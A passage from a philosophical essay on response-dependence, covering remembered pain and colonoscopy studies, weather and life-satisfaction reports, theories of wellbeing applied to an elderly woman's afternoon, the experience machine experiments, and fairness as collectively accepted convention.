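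Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could use the effect. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This extra time was less painful than the earlier part of the procedure, so average pain in the final minutes was 1.7 out of 10 instead of 2.5. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Slightly more of them returned for another colonoscopy in later years (53% against 48%). That difference could easily be due to chance, although it became significant after adjustment for medical history.

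A patient's memory seems to be a fair guide to how intense the pain was but a very poor guide to how long it lasted. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with the average pain that patients had reported during the procedure, compared with 0.44 for the peak, 0.33 for the end and only 0.10 for duration.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. If $V$ depends on how each moment feels, the extra minutes make the patient worse off and the better memory is partly an error, but if $V$ is the patient's own later verdict, the extra minutes may make the patient better off. The experiments show that the patient's moment-by-moment experience and later verdict can differ, but a doctor still has to decide which one matters.

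### Does the weather change how satisfied people are?

A question about life as a whole looks even easier to get wrong, because nobody can review a whole life during a telephone call. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people use their current mood as a shortcut. In one experiment, 84 people were interviewed on sunny or rainy days. Those interviewed on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer drew attention to the weather. People apparently discounted a gloomy mood once they noticed its cause, which suggests that they themselves did not regard it as evidence about their lives.

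The effect was suspiciously large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the difference of about 1.5 between recently married and recently widowed people. He cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations that found practically no effect, and a study of about a million Americans that found none even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days.

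Other large studies do find a tiny effect. In *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction*, Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017) estimate from Canadian surveys that an extra 6 millimeters of rain lowers life satisfaction by about 0.01 on a five-point scale. In *Happiness in the sky*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2025) followed nearly 30,000 people in China and found slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Can sunshine make you happier?*

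Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about mood, which the large surveys did not measure. But Lucas describes nine later experiments that manipulated mood, with samples five to ten times as large as those in the original studies. On average, the effect on life satisfaction was less than a tenth of what the early studies had found. The order of questions can still matter. In one large American survey, people reported lower satisfaction after questions about politics, although a single question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. Answers also vary for no obvious reason. When researchers asked the same people twice within an hour, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.62. Reports of life satisfaction are therefore noisy, but little evidence remains that rain or a passing mood seriously distorts them.

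### How much authority a self-report has

There is a good case that some self-reports, such as reports of toothache, should settle the matter. Lucas notes that we have no gold standard for checking reports of subjective wellbeing, whereas we can check reports of height with a tape measure. He also cites the psychologists Robinson and Clore, who argue that people can report a current feeling fairly easily by introspection, but for the distant past they rely on general beliefs about how such things usually feel.

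The experiments on remembered pain support this view more than they first appear to. We know the students misjudged the cold water only because we believe what they indicated on the dial at the time. The experiments therefore correct one kind of self-report with another, and give an overseer no independent way to overrule the subject.

Momentary reports also have problems. Lucas suggests that people who answer the same question many times a day may exaggerate the changes between answers. In the studies he reviews, a single overall judgment usually agreed with what friends and family reported at least as well as reports about particular episodes of the day did.

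Some sincere answers may express a response formed when the question is asked, rather than report an earlier one. If what matters is Ada's own verdict on her life, she may reach it only when somebody asks, and then she has no earlier verdict to misremember. She could still misunderstand the scale or base her verdict on a false belief. For example, she could have complete authority about how she feels and still not know that her friend had telephoned.

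## Theories of wellbeing, from least to most dependent on the subject's response

So far $R$ has stood for whichever of Ada's responses helps make her afternoon good. Philosophers disagree about what that response is, and some deny that her welfare depends on any response. They are asking what is good for Ada in itself, which excludes things that are merely useful to her, like the money that pays the carer, and things that would only make her a more admirable person.

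We can apply each theory to the same afternoon, when Ada enjoyed the roadworks and never learned that her friend had telephoned. Suppose she had been hoping for the call, and said that evening that she'd had a lovely day.

### Lists, hybrids and feelings

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, typically friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionists explain this by saying that these things develop human nature. If friendship is on the list, Ada lost something at three o'clock, and she would have lost it even if she had stopped caring about her friend. She is wrong about the facts, because she thinks nobody rang. She could also be wrong about what benefits her, for example if she thought that friends no longer mattered at her age. Her daughter could make the same two mistakes about Ada.

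The goods on an objective list can still involve the subject's responses. Friendship, for example, involves affection, and Kelley notes in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being* that some theorists list only goods that involve a positive attitude. But on this view the affection is part of the friendship, and Ada's valuing the friendship does not make it good for her.

Critics call these theories elitist because they allow a philosopher to tell Ada that something she neither wants nor enjoys is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* replies that a theory could be both elitist and true, and that believing something is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on them. A carer who made Ada sit through string quartets would also need a moral argument for doing so.

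Hybrid theorists accept part of the criticism. They hold that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she also enjoys it or wants it. A finely played string quartet does not benefit Ada if it bores her. But her enjoyment cannot make a worthless thing good for her, so a hybrid theorist has to decide whether watching men dig up a road is at all worthwhile. Kelley counts such theories as subjective because a benefit requires the subject's attitude, even if the size of the benefit depends on how worthwhile the thing is.

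Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration alone. On that measure, the students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial picked the worse one. It also follows that a long enough life as a barely conscious oyster would be better than eighty good years as a human, which many people reject. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind than others. But if reading Shakespeare is better than any amount of animal pleasure because it is nobler, then something besides pleasantness seems to make it good.

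For a hedonist, Ada's afternoon was as good as it felt. The call matters only if she would have enjoyed talking to her friend more than she enjoyed the roadworks. Telling her about the call afterwards would have made her day worse, but would not have revealed that it had been bad all along. Hedonists therefore have little use for favorable conditions, because the response that counts is the one Ada actually had.

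Hedonism belongs somewhere in the middle if we order the theories by how much Ada's own evaluation settles. Her enjoyment, like the toothache in Wright's test, does not depend on her opinion of it, and it would do her just as much good if she thought pleasure was worthless. But pleasure is still a response of hers, and on this theory nothing else about the afternoon matters in itself, so one could also call hedonism the most response-dependent theory of all.

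The usual labels, "subjective" and "objective", run into the same difficulty. Lin (2017), in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, defines subjectivism as the view that a thing is good for someone in itself exactly when, and as much as, she has a suitable favorable attitude to it under suitable conditions. This is a basic equation with an attitude as the response. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, classes hedonism as subjective only "arguably", and whether it is subjective seems to depend on what pleasure is. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, treats hedonism as objective if pleasure is a felt quality that an experience has regardless of the person's attitudes. But eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no obvious feeling in common, so some philosophers define pleasure as any experience that a person likes or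 wants to continue. On that definition, an attitude makes the experience good, and hedonism becomes hard to distinguish from a theory about desires.

### Desires, satisfaction and judgments

According to the simplest desire theory, Ada is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that a desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know about it. Ada wanted to talk to her friend and didn't, so the afternoon was worse for her than she realized. She can be wrong about whether she got what she wanted and whether she will like it, but not about whether it was worth wanting, because her wanting it makes it good for her, just as Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an act pious. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes this as the view that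 desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it.

The theory owes much of its popularity to economists, who could observe what people chose but not how they felt. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues follow a history by the philosopher L. W. Sumner in saying that economists first used preferences as a proxy for happiness, but that over the twentieth century people forgot this and began to treat satisfied preferences as wellbeing itself. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes a similar step in AI development, where engineers train systems on people's preferences and assume that this also aligns the systems with people's values.

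Actual desires are an unreliable standard of wellbeing. A thirsty man may want to drink a glass of liquid soap that he thinks is lemonade. Derek Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes people crave it every morning. The supply is free and unlimited, so anyone addicted would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet there seems to be no reason to start. Such cases have led many theorists to appeal to the desires people would have if they were better informed. Parfit's case also suggests giving priority to *global* desires, which concern the shape of one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, and that preference outweighs any number of satisfied cravings.

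Many social scientists treat wellbeing as satisfaction with one's life. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that this view is really a global desire theory. In Sumner's 1996 version, wellbeing is *authentic happiness*, or satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if no fact the person is missing would change it, and autonomous if it does not come from manipulation or from having learned to expect very little. Ada's contentment on Tuesday evening was not informed, because the news about the call would have ended it.

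Valerie Tiberius (2018) holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfills her values over time, provided the values suit her. For Tiberius, valuing something involves a fairly stable pattern of emotion, desire and judgment. If Ada values her friendships in this way, the missed call made the afternoon go worse for her, even though she judged the day lovely, because she did not get to act as a friend. Judgment matters more here than in a simple desire theory, but feeling matters too.

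Dale Dorsey gives judgment the whole job. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, states the theory in roughly this form:

$$x \text{ is good for } S \iff S \text{ would believe, under conditions } C, \text{ that } x \text{ is good for } S$$

Dorsey starts with the example of a recovering addict who craves a drug but does not value taking it. Calling the drug good for her because she craves it would favor her craving over her own values, so he thinks only valuing should count toward what is good for someone. On his account, to value something for oneself is to believe that it is good for oneself.

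The two conditions in $C$ deal with awkward cases. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for him but that none of the things philosophers do all day are, so his beliefs must be made coherent before they count. Someone else may think that being a philosopher is good for him because he expects fame and fortune from it, so he must have fully considered what it would be like.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Response that helps constitute this | What Ada can get wrong | What her daughter can get wrong | The missed call |
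|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list, perfectionism | Having goods such as friendship and knowledge | None | Whether she has them, and whether they are good for her | The same | A loss, even if Ada didn't care |
| Hybrid | Enjoying or wanting worthwhile things | Enjoyment or desire, as one of two requirements | Whether what she enjoys is worthwhile | That, and whether Ada enjoys it | A loss, since Ada would have welcomed it |
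| Hedonism (felt quality) | More pleasure than pain | How experiences feel | How past or future experiences feel | How Ada feels | A loss only if talking would have felt better |
| Hedonism (attitude) | Experiences one likes while having them | Liking an experience | What she liked or will like | What Ada likes | A loss only if she would have liked talking more |
| Actual desires | Getting what one wants | Desire | Whether she got it, and whether she will like it | What Ada wants, and whether she got it | A loss, though Ada never felt it |
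| Authentic happiness | Informed, autonomous satisfaction with one's life | Satisfaction | Whether unknown facts would change it | How satisfied Ada is, and what would change that | Undermines Ada's satisfaction |
| Value fulfillment | Fulfilling values that suit one | Emotion, desire and judgment together | Whether she fulfills her values, and whether they suit her | What Ada values, and whether she fulfills it | A loss if she values the friendship |
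| Judgment subjectivism | Having what one would judge good for oneself | Judgment | What she would judge after full consideration | The same | A loss if she would judge it one |

The further down the table a theory is, the more Ada's own evaluation settles and the less she can be wrong about. A list theorist can tell her that she is mistaken about what happened and about what is good for her, while a desire theorist can correct her only about what happened and how she will like things. If everything she now believed to be good for her were good for her, others could correct her only by reminding her of what she believed.

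On Dorsey's less extreme theory, Ada's sincere judgment can be wrong, but only if it differs from the one she would make after full consideration. This difference is the condition gap. Whether Tuesday afternoon was good for her then depends heavily on how we state the conditions. It was probably a poor afternoon if full consideration includes knowing about the call, but a lovely one if it includes only what she experienced from her chair.

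The daughter gains much less from the move toward judgment. She can misread her mother's response on any theory that includes one. The move mostly changes what she needs to find out. On a list theory she needs to know about the call, and on Dorsey's theory she also needs to know what her mother would think of it.

### Can something be good for a person it leaves cold?

Peter Railton gives the best-known argument for making welfare depend partly on the subject's response. He holds that whatever is good for someone in itself must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. He thinks a theory that denied this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates this with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames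 her. It would be perverse to insist that work, family and religion are good for Ann because they are good for most people.

Philosophers have turned this thought into requirements of very different strengths. On Dorsey's version, often called the *resonance constraint*, a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo finds this too strong. He imagines a person who enjoys a life of eating, dancing, reading and playing but never values enjoyment. The constraint seems to imply that her life went no better for her than a life spent staring at a wall without emotion.

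Fanciullo proposes a weaker *engagement constraint*: a thing is good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling on her part. Ann's job fails this test, but the unappreciated dancing passes. He requires a feeling because people can want things that don't appeal to them. Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to switch on any radio that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good about a radio being on. Switching on more radios would fulfill his desires without seeming to do him any good, which is a problem for any desire theory that counts such urges. Ada's hope that the telephone would ring is different, because the idea of talking to her friend appealed to her.

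Alwood argues that no theory can guarantee that people will recognize their own good. Suppose that a desire theory is true, but John is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. He gets many of the ordinary things he wants. He agrees that he got what he wanted but insists that it did not benefit him. He is mistaken, and if he makes the same mistake all his life, he is thoroughly estranged from his own good. The same could happen to someone who believes any other false theory of wellbeing. Alwood adds that even a person with the authority to settle what is good for her could later forget what she had settled, as Ada might, because her memory is poor.

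Railton's thought therefore seems to support less than people often claim. It counts against lists of goods that a person could have while feeling nothing. But hedonism, hybrid theories and a list limited to goods like friendship can all satisfy it, so it doesn't favor theories based on judgment over these.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is meant to show that welfare depends on more than how life feels. The machine can give a person any experience she likes, such as that of writing a great novel or loving someone who loves her back. Meanwhile she floats in a tank and doesn't remember having plugged in. If only the way life feels matters to her welfare, she should plug in for good. Most people say they wouldn't. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students given the choice preferred reality.

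Their reluctance may have had other causes. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Some worried that it would break down, although the story rules this out. Others mentioned duties to their families, which have nothing to do with what is good for the person choosing. People may also prefer things to stay as they are, which psychologists call *status quo bias*.

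To test this last explanation, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He told people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave it. In one version, where their real life was in a maximum security prison, only 3 of 24 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites that result as a sign of status quo bias, but people would refuse prison without any such bias. The version where the real person was a millionaire in Monaco is more useful, and about half the people still preferred to stay in the machine.

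De Brigard concluded that the usual reaction to Nozick's experience machine is not evidence that people value contact with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) names risk aversion as a further influence. But *Experience machine experiments* reports Basil Smith's suggestion that people may stay in the machine for a good reason, because they may want to keep relationships that leaving would end.

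Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked people to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. This time about 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that this does not show that reality counts for nothing, because someone could value both reality and pleasure and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life for him.

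The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that study badly flawed because participants weren't given the option of answering that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's reply is fairly convincing. Participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the options. But the result doesn't show how much reality matters to anyone, because a person who suspects that it might matter slightly loses nothing by choosing it if they would be just as happy.

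Small changes to the story also change people's answers. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without replacing the world around them, so participants may have been answering a different question. Together, the experiments suggest that many people give some weight to contact with reality, but that a good number of them would trade it for enough pleasure. Nozick's story therefore seems a weaker objection to hedonism than philosophers long assumed, though it still has some force.

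Bronsteen and colleagues used less exotic stories. Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is happy, but she has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version she is that ballerina and still wants to be, but she is miserable. Across this and similar stories, people rated how well the person's life was going at 5.57 out of 7 when the person was happy without getting what they wanted, and at 3.71 when they got what they wanted but were unhappy. The comparison is rough, because Bronsteen and colleagues cannot be sure that the happy Jenny is as happy as the ballerina is successful. In a separate study, success and fulfilled preferences also raised the ratings, but by less than happiness did. Few philosophers, by contrast, accept hedonism. In a survey that the paper cites, 13% did, while 19% accepted a desire theory and 53% an objective list theory.

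Ada's afternoon is closer to another example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Shelly Kagan. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people feel that a man with the same experiences and a loving family has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral feelings affect such comparisons. Those feelings could easily affect how we judge Ada's case too, since it is hard to think about the missed call without being annoyed at the carer.

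### Grass and strangers

John Rawls's grass counter example challenges theories that let the subject decide what is worth doing, just as the experience machine challenges theories that ignore the world outside the subject's mind. In Rawls's example, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all about the lives open to her and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If her informed desires determine her good, counting grass is the best life for her, which most people find hard to believe.

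A hybrid theorist can say that the counting is worthless and so does her no good, however much she wants to do it. For a hedonist, the answer depends on whether she enjoys it. A subjectivist can accept that the counting is good for her, provided that she is informed and isn't suffering from a neurosis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some people will probably agree. Her desire would not be enough on Dorsey's theory, but the counting would be good for her if she also judged, on full consideration, that it was.

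Part of the example's force probably comes from what the mathematician gives up. Watching a road crew is not obviously more worthwhile than counting grass, but few people would deny that it did Ada some good. They might well object if she had turned down a visit from her friend to do it. So the example seems stronger against the claim that counting grass is the *best* life for the mathematician than against the claim that it does her any good.

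Desire theories also have trouble with desires about things remote from a person's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping that he recovers, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers years later, Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to see how Parfit's own life has gone better. It makes sense to care about such a stranger, but what a person cares about and what benefits her are different things. Sobel notes that theorists have to separate the two to allow for self-sacrifice. If people always benefited from getting what they most wanted, someone who willingly gave up her own happiness for others might have made no sacrifice. He adds that it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires count toward wellbeing.

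We could count only desires about things that enter the person's own experience. That excludes the stranger, but it also excludes the missed call, and the theory can no longer answer the experience machine objection. Dorsey's solution is neater. He thinks being a philosopher is good for *him*, but he can value the healing of a stranger's broken leg without thinking that it is, and only the first kind of valuing counts toward his welfare. However, this account uses "good for" to explain what is good for a person. Johnston's worry about jokes then applies here too, since Ada's belief that the afternoon was good for her needs some content before it can settle whether it was.

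### Infants and nihilists

Lin objects to subjectivism by asking what it implies about newborn babies. A baby can be better or worse off, but it cannot judge that anything is good for it or be satisfied with its life as a whole. The theories near the bottom of the table therefore seem to leave it with no welfare. Lin does not think subjectivists can avoid this objection by limiting their theories to adults, because we may have reason enough to reject a theory if it is false of newborns. Fanciullo similarly argues that we do not seem to mean something radically different when we say that happiness is good for a baby and when we say that it is good for us.

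The obvious remedy is to rely on a simpler attitude such as desire, which a baby may well have. But this brings back a puzzle Ben Bradley raised about a person who wants her own life to go badly. If her life is going badly, she is getting what she wants, which makes it go better, and then she is no longer getting what she wants. The theory sometimes doesn't determine how well she is doing. *In defence of welfare subjectivism* tries to avoid both problems by combining two theories, so that a person's welfare depends on her judgments about what is good or bad for her if she can make such judgments, and otherwise on her desires.

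Kelley raises a related problem that this combination does not seem to solve. Felicity is a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She has a happy marriage, children who love her, close friends and a distinguished career, and dies peacefully at 85. Mallory came to the same conclusion, and is now a prisoner whose captors torture her every day. Each woman's beliefs are coherent, and each would keep them after considering everything. On Dorsey's theory, nothing was good for Felicity after she became convinced. If we extend the theory to harms in the natural way, nothing was bad for Mallory after she did, and neither woman's life was better than the other's while they held this belief.

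A defender of the theory could object that Kelley assumes Felicity's life went well. Kelley answers that almost any argument from a counterexample assumes something a determined defender could deny. This seems fair, particularly in Mallory's case, since attending a seminar doesn't make torture harmless. Both women are capable of judging what is good for them, so the combined theory still relies on their judgments and gives the same result.

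The combined theory would also have an odd consequence if Ada's mind got worse. Suppose she likes and wants to spend her afternoons in her chair by the window, but would judge on full consideration that they do nothing for her. On this theory, the afternoons would do nothing for her while she could still make that judgment, but would start to do her good once she lost the ability to make it, because her desires would then determine what is good for her.

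## Fairness as a convention that collective acceptance creates

Ada's enjoyment of an afternoon is her own response to her own life, but the responses that make a division between two people fair, if any do, may belong to both of them or to everyone around them. Some facts clearly exist because a group accepts them. If nobody took a banknote in payment, it would have the same ink and paper but would not be money. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness also depends on collective acceptance.

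Suppose Ada's town offers each family $100 a month toward weekend care, and Ada's daughter and son visit equally often. Each of them claims $30, $50 or $70 without seeing the other's form, and the town pays only if the two claims total exactly $100. The table gives the daughter's payment first and the son's second.

| | Son claims $30 | Son claims $50 | Son claims $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daughter claims $30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30, 70 |
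| **Daughter claims $50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Daughter claims $70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three pairs of claims that pay out are all *Nash equilibria*, which means that neither player could do better by changing only their own claim. If the son expects his sister to claim $70, he should claim $30, however much he resents it. But they cannot work out from the rules and their own interests which pair to aim for.

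Suppose that in this town the older child always claims $70 and the younger $30, and that Ada's daughter is the older. This practice is a *convention* as David Lewis defined the term in 1969. *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. Everyone follows the practice and expects everyone else to. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes (here, both siblings prefer any pair of claims that pays to any pair that doesn't). Each wants everyone to follow the practice as long as nearly everyone does, and would want the same for some alternative, such as claiming $50 each, if that were the practice instead. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

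People can have a convention without agreeing to it. David Hume's example was two men in a boat who row in time without having promised to. He thought property arose in a similar way, because everybody gains if people leave one another's possessions alone.

Lewis's conditions cover what people do, expect and prefer, but not what they ought to do. Margaret Gilbert objects that this leaves out something essential to conventions. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as his own, and they will blame him for it. If the son claimed $50, for example, his sister would get nothing and would be furious. Gilbert answers that a tendency is not enough, since a group could follow a convention without anyone regarding it as a norm. Her objection matters for fairness because everyone in a town could claim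 this way without thinking it fair.

### How acceptance makes something so

In John Searle's theory of institutions, a group creates institutional facts by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson 2003) gives the example of the rule that bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. Once people accept this rule, the bills can settle debts, which they could not do through their physical makeup alone. Similarly, if Ada's town collectively accepts that a 70–30 split in favor of the older child counts as fair, her children's split counts as fair there.

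Hindriks turns this idea into a basic equation for what he calls *acceptance-dependence*:

$$x \text{ is } F \text{ in context } C \iff \text{group } G \text{ in context } C \text{ accepts } x \text{ as } F$$

Often the group accepts a general rule without considering the particular case. Hindriks has a second version for such cases, in which $x$ is $F$ if it is $F$ according to a rule that the group accepts or an authority has declared. The town's rule covers Ada's children even though the town never discussed them.

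These equations differ from the one for red because they require actual responses from several people. A tomato that nobody ever sees can still be red, but shells are money in a place only as long as enough people there accept them. Hindriks concludes that such properties are less objective than colors. People can also change them by negotiation. If the town's younger children persuaded enough of their neighbors to accept equal claims, a different split would count as fair.

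A group can delegate its acceptance to an authority. Hindriks imagines a game in which the score is whatever the referee calls. A bribed referee who awards a goal he doesn't believe in has still changed the score. He could not award one while the ball was at midfield, however, and he has his authority only because enough people accept it. No authority can make a song popular by declaring it so, because popularity depends on people liking the song. It isn't obvious whether fairness is more like the score or popularity. A judge can rule that a division is fair, but if everybody involved goes on resenting it, the ruling may not seem to have made it fair.

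### Three questions about $70

Ada's daughter gets $70 and her brother gets $30. We can ask whether this split follows the local norm, whether the town accepts that norm, and whether the norm is fair. The split follows the norm if the daughter is the older child. The town accepts the norm if its people have the right attitudes, which a survey could measure. But the brother can know both facts and still complain that he does half the visiting for less than a third of the money. His complaint may be wrong, but he is not confused about what the town accepts.

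Discussions of conventions also rely on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game with two straightforward equilibria, each better for a different player, and remarks that intuitively neither is fair. Ada's children would be in this position if the town abolished the $50 claim. In the equilibrium where they choose at random and independently, each claims $70 with a probability of 0.7. Their claims then match only 42% of the time, and each gets $21 a month on average, which is less than the son gets now. If they both followed the same coin toss, their claims would always match and they would average $50 each. The town could adopt either the coin toss or the 70–30 split as its convention, so anyone who calls the coin toss fairer must be using a standard other than which one the town has adopted.

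Conventionalists think that this standard is another convention. Ken Binmore, in *Conventions*, observes that people readily accept that language and money are conventional, but resist when philosophers like Hume suggest the same about ethics. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he argues that fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of many equilibria without a fight. A conventionalist can explain the son's complaint as an appeal to another norm that the town accepts, such as equal pay for equal work, or as a proposal to replace the present one. Conventionalism explains why ideas of fairness vary between societies and why people have them at all. It is harder to accept in the case of a town where everybody, including the younger children, accepts that younger children should get nothing. The conventionalist then has to say that this is fair there, or that it is unfair only by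 the norms of some other group.

John Rawls objected that equilibria can reward whoever is best able to hold out. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he discusses Richard Braithwaite's bargaining theory about two neighbors who play music. If one is a drummer who doesn't care whether the other plays, and the other is a violinist who needs quiet, the theory implies that the drummer may fairly play whenever he likes. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong. He proposed asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Ada's children would have little reason to choose the 70–30 rule if neither knew who was older. T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and the son apparently could reject this one. Both philosophers replace what people actually accept with what they would or could accept in better circumstances. That raises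 Euthyphro's question again, of whether a principle is fair because nobody could reasonably reject it, or nobody could reasonably reject it because it is fair.

G. A. Cohen gives acceptance an even smaller role. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he separates rules of regulation, which a society adopts for various purposes, from principles of justice, which are not the kind of thing a society adopts. On his view, the town can choose its rule, but its choice doesn't determine whether the rule is just.

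Whatever justice is, one can also doubt that collective acceptance creates genuine obligations. Hindriks (2013) argues that Searle's case depends on the premise that collective acceptance can generate obligations without support from moral principles, and that Searle's account of acceptance does not adequately support this premise. If a gang accepts that shopkeepers owe it protection money, for example, its members will treat the payments as due, but it is hard to believe that the shopkeepers are really obliged to pay.

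The critics seem right that a group can accept an unfair norm, but conventionalists are probably right about much of everyday fairness. If the siblings take turns hosting Ada at Christmas, it is unfair for one of them to break the rotation, but only because they have this arrangement and have made plans around it. Here acceptance helps to create the unfairness, though perhaps only because the arrangement was reasonable to begin with.

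### What a group can get wrong about itself

If a society accepts that cowry shells count as money, nobody could later discover that they had never been money there. Thomasson contrasts this with people who treated whales as fish and were mistaken. She starts from the rule that a thing belongs to an institutional kind exactly when it meets some set of conditions that the group accepts as sufficient. The group therefore cannot be wrong about those conditions, because its acceptance makes them sufficient. Such a kind also cannot exist while the whole group is ignorant of its nature.

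This protects a group from error about the conditions it accepts as sufficient, but its members can still be wrong about other things. They may think that God makes someone their king when their own acceptance does. Outsiders have no such protection, so an anthropologist could be completely wrong about what counts as money in the society.

Members can also misapply their own rule. A perfect forgery is not a dollar bill even if every shopkeeper takes it, because the Bureau did not issue it. If Ada's children were twins and the family had misremembered which was born first, the whole town might wrongly agree that the split followed its norm. Self-interest makes such mistakes more likely. In a bargaining experiment, Bicchieri and Chavez, in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, found that people's beliefs about what a fairness norm allowed were biased in their own favor.

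Accepted conditions may also leave some cases open. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that if collective attitudes fixed the boundaries of social kinds, people would have infallible access to those boundaries. That is incompatible, it argues, with the vagueness of kinds such as money. The Bank of England, for instance, leaves shares in money market funds out of its measure of money, while the European Central Bank includes them. The argument counts against the view that acceptance settles every case. Thomasson's more limited claim seems to survive, since people can accept that dollar bills are money without accepting anything about fund shares.

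Some social facts, however, are unlike money. Thomasson notes that a group can be bigoted without anyone believing that it is. Bigotry depends on what people think about other groups, and it can exist even if nobody has the idea of bigotry. If unfairness is like this, a whole society could treat its younger children unfairly without accepting, or even suspecting, that it does.

### When everyone misjudges everyone else

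Perhaps most people in Ada's town privately think that equal claims would be fairer, but each supposes that the others support the 70–30 rule. They all go on claiming as before, and each takes the lack of complaints as confirmation that the others support the rule. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Hindriks holds that a community as a whole cannot be mistaken about an acceptance-dependent matter, provided that its members' beliefs about one another are correct, a condition this town does not meet.

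Whether the town accepts its norm then depends on what we mean by acceptance. The practice can still be a convention in Lewis's sense, because everyone follows it, expects others to, and would lose money by departing from it alone. In public, people also treat it as binding, but most do not endorse it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found something similar among young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this belief, more men signed their wives up for a job-matching service.

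We can measure pluralistic ignorance with a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs about what others do, and *normative expectations* are beliefs about what others think people ought to do. As Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe her account in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they have both. We could therefore ask 100 people in Ada's town what they expect others to claim, what they expect others to approve of, and what they themselves think is right. Suppose 80 favor equal claims, but the average guess is that only 25 do. The 70–30 norm is then in force, and the town's normative expectations are off by 55 people. If we asked only what the local norm was, we would miss this gap.

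### Dividing money in 15 societies

Economists study norms of division with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, each gets their share, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knew this and also cared only about money would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40% to 45% on average, with half the most common offer, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

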